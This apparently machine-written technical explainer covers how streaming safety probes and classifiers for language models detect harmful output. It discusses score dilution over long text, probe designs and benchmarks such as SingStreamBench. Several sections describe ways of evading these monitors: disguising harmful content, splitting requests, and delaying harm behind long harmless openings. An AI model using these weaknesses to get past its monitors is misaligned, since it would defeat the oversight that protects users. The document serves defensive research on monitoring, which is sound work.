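Suppose a detector gives the first 1,000 tokens of an answer a logit of −4 and the next 50, which are harmful, a logit of +3. The mean over the whole answer is

(1,000 × (−4) + 50 × 3) / 1,050 ≈ −3.67.

This average is far below the alarm threshold of 0. The harmful passage would need to be 1,334 tokens long to bring it above 0. The mean over a 16-token window crosses 0 after 10 harmful tokens, whether the opening has 100 tokens or 100,000, because the window includes only the latest 16 tokens.

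The same dilution occurs if a linear probe scores the average of the hidden states, the method Jiao and colleagues used to compare layers. Because the probe is linear, this gives the same logit as scoring each hidden state and averaging the logits.

Softmax weights, which give high-scoring tokens more influence, only delay the problem. The 50 harmful tokens get 98 per cent of the weight when they follow 1,000 harmless ones, but only 5 per cent when they follow a million.

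| Harmless tokens before the harm | Plain mean | Softmax-weighted mean | Highest 16-token mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −3.67 | 2.87 | 3 |
| 10,000 | −3.97 | 1.92 | 3 |
| 100,000 | −4.00 | −1.52 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | −4.00 | −3.64 | 3 |

A detector can also avoid averaging. HaloGuard 2.0 raises an alarm when one token reaches a probability of 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. If each harmful token has a logit of +3, a probability of 0.95, this rule would stop the answer at the second one. Lenin and colleagues chose the rule so that a harmful answer of one to three tokens could trigger it, since answers that short can't trigger a rule based on long windows.

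### Maximums and rolling means for long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested several ways to prevent dilution. Google DeepMind's researchers trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones made by combining short requests with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

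The attention probe, an existing design, averages token scores with softmax weights. It learns the weights separately from the scores, so the weights don't follow the scores as closely as in the table above. But enough harmless text can still dilute a short harmful request's effect on the average.

The researchers' MultiMax probe replaces the weighted average with a maximum. It has several sets of learned weights, called heads, and each head scores every token. With y_j for the processed hidden state of token j and v_h for the weights of head h, the probe's score is

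max_j(v₁ · y_j) + max_j(v₂ · y_j) + … + max_j(v_H · y_j).

If the highest score on a prompt is 2 for one head of a two-headed probe and −1 for the other, the probe adds these to give the prompt a score of 1. More harmless text can't lower this score, because it can't lower either head's maximum.

The maximum of rolling means keeps the softmax weights but applies them only within short windows. For the ten-token window ending at token t, each head computes

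v̄(t) = Σ α_j · v_j / Σ α_j,

where v_j is the score of token j, α_j is its attention weight, and both sums run over the ten tokens. The probe then uses the highest window average. A token competes for weight with only nine others, however long the prompt.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, softmax over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
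| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention, maximum of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The two probes that averaged over the whole prompt missed most of the attacks. A lower threshold for long prompts would probably not fix the linear probe, because the 50 harmful tokens from the example would raise the mean of a 900,000-token prompt by only 0.0004, and the means of ordinary prompts probably differ by much more than that. The paper says at one point that softmax weighting makes the attention probe flag too much on long inputs, but in these results it flagged far too little.

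Taking the maximum token score reduced misses but raised more false alarms, since a single misleading token among hundreds of thousands can determine the result. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.1 per cent of the harmless long prompts. Rolling means gave a better balance, probably because several neighbouring tokens usually have to score highly to produce a high mean. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times as much compute.

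These results all concern long inputs. None of the experiments tested whether a probe could flag a response partway through, and few responses are anywhere near 900,000 tokens long. The error rates therefore can't be applied to long outputs, although the arithmetic of dilution is the same for them.

Dilution is mostly a danger for detectors that summarize the whole answer before scoring it. The main remedy is to score the answer by its highest moving average. A streaming detector that stops an answer when a short moving average reaches a threshold already does this, because the highest average reaches the threshold exactly when at least one of the averages does.

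A window of ten tokens, or even 40, can miss harm that depends on statements far apart in the text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a 40-token window in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which introduced the maximum of rolling means as a way to combine probe scores. They wanted to find conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. On their test sets, probes that took all the tokens into account did better overall than those that used a maximum. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on its full context.

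### Training data in which harm comes first

Scoring tokens separately prevents dilution, but the scores may still be wrong if harm in the training data almost always starts at the beginning of a response. In HaloGuard's first training set, only 3,122 of the 144,721 unsafe responses (2.2 per cent) had any harmless text before the harm. Lenin and colleagues explain that when models give harmful answers, the harm tends to start immediately.

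The set also had 333,811 safe responses. Fewer than 1 per cent of all responses that began with a harmless token later became harmful. A detector could therefore classify the rest of a response as safe after one harmless token and be right more than 99 per cent of the time on this data. Training would do little to make it respond to later tokens.

When harm appears early, a detector is also more likely to judge the prompt and ignore the response. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and the guard handled only 13.9 per cent of the pairs correctly. A guard that relies on the prompt tends to flag any answer to a suspicious prompt, even a refusal, within the first few tokens. When a harmless prompt leads to an answer that turns harmful later, the prompt gives the guard little evidence of that harm.

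To correct the guard, Lenin and colleagues trained it further on 106,043 responses designed around its mistakes. About half were unsafe, and 51.2 per cent of those became harmful only after the first token. About a third of the responses with a harmless first token later became harmful, so the guard could no longer rely on the first token alone. They then averaged the guard's weights from before and after this training.

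The average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38 per cent. This is good evidence that the guard relied less on the prompt, but weaker evidence about late harm, because F1 for whole responses doesn't depend on when an alarm comes. An onset at the second token also counts the same towards the 51.2 per cent as one at the thousandth, so the guard may have had few examples with very long openings.

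### A memory that settles on "safe"

A recurrent detector's memory may also delay the rise in its score when harmful content follows a long harmless opening. Suppose one number in Kelp's gated memory is −0.9, which means "safe", and the candidate value at every harmful token is +0.9. With an update gate of 0.05, the number crosses 0 after 14 harmful tokens.

A longer opening doesn't by itself lengthen this delay. Each number in the memory stays between −1 and 1, so thousands of harmless tokens can't push it much further towards "safe" than a hundred can. The delay grows only if the gate shrinks. With a gate of 0.005, the same change would take 139 tokens.

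Training could produce such small gates. If a harmless opening almost never leads to harm in the training data, a detector that stops updating its memory loses little accuracy and avoids some false alarms. Each proposed replacement also depends partly on the old memory, so a memory that indicates safe text could make the proposals indicate less harm. Training on examples of late harm should then improve both the memory and the scores.

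SingProbe's attention block has a different risk. Its softmax weights may be spread over a long opening, leaving little weight for newer tokens. But the block also adds the current token's query to the weighted average, so new evidence can reach the classifier without competing with older tokens.

No published study appears to isolate this cause in text. The nearest evidence is in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), which covers a model that generates video in chunks. The researchers changed the text request partway through 360 videos, and 120 of the new requests were harmless. A guard's score rose by an average of 2.44 after an unsafe change and 0.14 after a harmless one, so it responded to the harm and not just to the change.

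The guard was still slow, however. Without a safeguard, viewers would have seen an average of 10.93 harmful frames. The paper's own policy for allocating a limited number of checks reduced this to 6.63, while having a video model check every chunk reduced it to 1.48. The paper attributes the slowness to the generator's stored state, which still holds the harmless opening after the picture has changed. The limit on checks may also account for part of the gap, and a language model's hidden states may change faster. The result is a reason to test text monitors for a similar lag, but it doesn't show that they have one.

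### SingStreamBench

Ant Group's researchers built SingStreamBench because most unsafe responses in existing datasets become harmful near the start. They also checked FineHarm's labels by hand and found many errors. SingStreamBench's six tiers vary the text before the harm and include harmless responses for comparison.

| Tier | Query | Response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | Ordinary performance |
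| 1 | Unsafe | Refusal | False alarms caused by the query |
| 2 | Original | Safe opening, safe continuation | False alarms caused by the opening |
| 3 | Original | Background or disclaimer, then harm | Detection after a harmless opening |
| 4 | Original with added background | Original harmful response | Detection with a complicated query |
| 5 | One unsafe question among safe ones | Safe text, then harm | Detection with a complicated query and a harmless opening |

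The researchers started with responses from existing safety datasets and kept only those whose labels three language models unanimously confirmed. The models then wrote the added text. Finally, Kimi-K2.6 located each onset of harmful content by labeling prefixes of the text, each one sentence longer than the last.

The full benchmark has 2,428 samples, and people checked a core set of 210. The table gives the T-AUC of three detectors. Qwen3Guard-Stream runs in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe. Both versions of SingProbe read Ling-3.0-flash.

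| Detector | Core set | Full benchmark | FineHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 0.868 | 0.845 | 0.955 |
| SingProbe, all tokens weighted equally in training | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.947 |
| SingProbe | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.955 |

Qwen3Guard-Stream and SingProbe are tied on FineHarm. On the core set, Qwen3Guard-Stream ranks about 13 in 100 pairs of safe and unsafe tokens in the wrong order, compared with 4 in 100 for SingProbe. Two detectors can therefore perform equally well on FineHarm, yet one can do much worse than the other on a benchmark with more harmless openings and misleading queries.

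The size of the difference is less certain, partly because Kimi-K2.6 also helped label SingProbe's training data. The benchmarks also label tokens differently. SingStreamBench counts every token after the onset as unsafe, while FineHarm counts only the content words of harmful sentences. This labeling difference could explain part of each detector's change from one benchmark to the other.

These scores also combine all six tiers, so they don't isolate late harm. For example, Qwen3Guard-Stream might lose most of its points on refusals to unsafe queries but do well on harm that follows a long opening. Separate results for tiers 3 and 5, and the detection delay after onset at a fixed false alarm rate, would give a clearer measure of performance on late harm.

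The equally weighted version of SingProbe, which differs from the standard one only in its training loss, still beat Qwen3Guard-Stream on the core set by about 5 points. The training loss therefore can't explain the whole gap between the standard version and Qwen3Guard-Stream.

### Disguised content

Disguised content can get past a detector even if it comes at the start. Cunningham and colleagues found two general types of attack on Anthropic's earlier safeguards, which used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. In one type, the attacker scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text, and the model put the pieces back together. In the other, the model wrote its answer in substitute terms or figurative language. The response classifier didn't receive the prompt, so it sometimes lacked the information needed to interpret the answer.

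Such disguises often make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Under two attacks that combined splitting and disguise, its accuracy fell to 32.3 and 49 per cent. This difference suggests that an attacker might find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

To address this, Anthropic replaced both classifiers with the exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt. Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about weapons.

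| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries by testers | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such an attack | 27 hours | 100 hours |

The rate of vulnerabilities fell by about half, but the counts are small. At the earlier rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities. If both systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance.

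The systems also protected different models. The separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because earlier work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The difference in classifier size is a more serious problem for the comparison. The exchange classifier, which Anthropic made from Claude Haiku 3.5, was larger than the earlier response classifier, so it might have recognized more disguises even without the prompt. Running the same classifier with and without the prompt would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of size.

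The prompt may still plausibly help, since some disguised answers can't be understood without it. The exchange classifier could also detect a scattered request once the model began to reassemble it. An intrinsic monitor has this context automatically, but it can come to rely too much on the prompt, as HaloGuard's first version did.

A probe that reads hidden states can still miss harmful content in disguise. In another test from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as parts of stories. The rolling-means probe missed 42.5 per cent of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed 20.7 per cent. The probe did better on harmful requests altered with publicly known jailbreaks, missing 2.4 per cent while Flash missed 8.7 per cent. These tests concern prompts, so a probe might do better once the model starts to answer and has to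 represent what the story means.

McKenzie and colleagues found that wording can mislead a probe. In one example, their attention probe gave its highest danger score to the name of an illegal device. But it put most of its attention weight on nearby words that suggested a research purpose, and rated the request as low-stakes. They also found that a harmful request could score lower when it followed an ordinary one. They used about 100 hand-written prompts to look for weaknesses, so these examples don't show how often such errors occur.

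### Harm split across several requests

A user can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. A detector that judges each answer separately may then find nothing to flag. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the rolling-means probe missed 26.3 per cent of artificial conversations that slowly escalated towards a cyberattack and flagged 11.5 per cent of similar conversations that stayed harmless. A linear probe that used its highest moving average missed 5.4 per cent of the escalating conversations but flagged 75.4 per cent of the harmless ones.

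Timing is hard to measure in such cases because the onset of harm is open to dispute. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes records of AI agents carrying out harmful tasks in steps. It originally placed the onset at the request that made the harmful goal achievable, but the agents had often done something clearly harmful, such as gaining unauthorized access, several requests earlier. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 5 mark a second onset in 1,164 harmful records, at the first concretely harmful action.

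Suppose the first harmful action comes at request 5, the goal becomes achievable at request 8, and the detector raises an alarm at request 6. The alarm is one request late if onset is defined as the first harmful action, but two requests early if onset is defined as the point when the goal becomes achievable. The first definition is more useful for a service meant to prevent any harmful action.

The early harmful actions may partly result from how the researchers made the records. The model that generated them had access to the final goal, and the researchers give this as the reason it acted harmfully so soon. An agent that received one innocent-looking request at a time might leave less evidence, so real cases could be harder to detect.

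### Deliberately delayed harm

No published study appears to measure how well an intrinsic monitor detects harm that someone has deliberately delayed to get past it. SingStreamBench comes closest, but its openings are background information, disclaimers and answers to ordinary questions, none of them chosen for lowering a particular monitor's score. The benchmark also uses recorded responses, so SingProbe reads the hidden states of a model that didn't write the text.

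Anthropic's testers could try any attack on the system that combined a probe with a text classifier, and some may have used long openings to delay the harm. But the published results don't group attacks by when the harm began, and they cover the combined system rather than the probe alone. Cunningham and colleagues also tested the probe separately, but they cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, which excludes any harm that begins later.

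Developers could start by testing whether the monitor misses more harm when it comes late in an answer. They would have the monitored model write answers in which similar harmful passages follow harmless openings of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, along with harmless answers of the same lengths. They could fix the false alarm rate for whole answers at each length, then measure how many harmful passages the monitor missed and how many tokens it took to flag the rest. If it missed more after longer openings, they could look for the cause by retraining it on more examples of late harm or resetting its memory at intervals.

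A second test would need skilled people who can see the monitor's decisions and adapt to them, because a monitor that handles ordinary long openings may still fail on one that an attacker has chosen carefully. Attackers with access to a model's internals can also target the activations directly, which is one reason McKenzie and colleagues recommend probes as only one of several safeguards.
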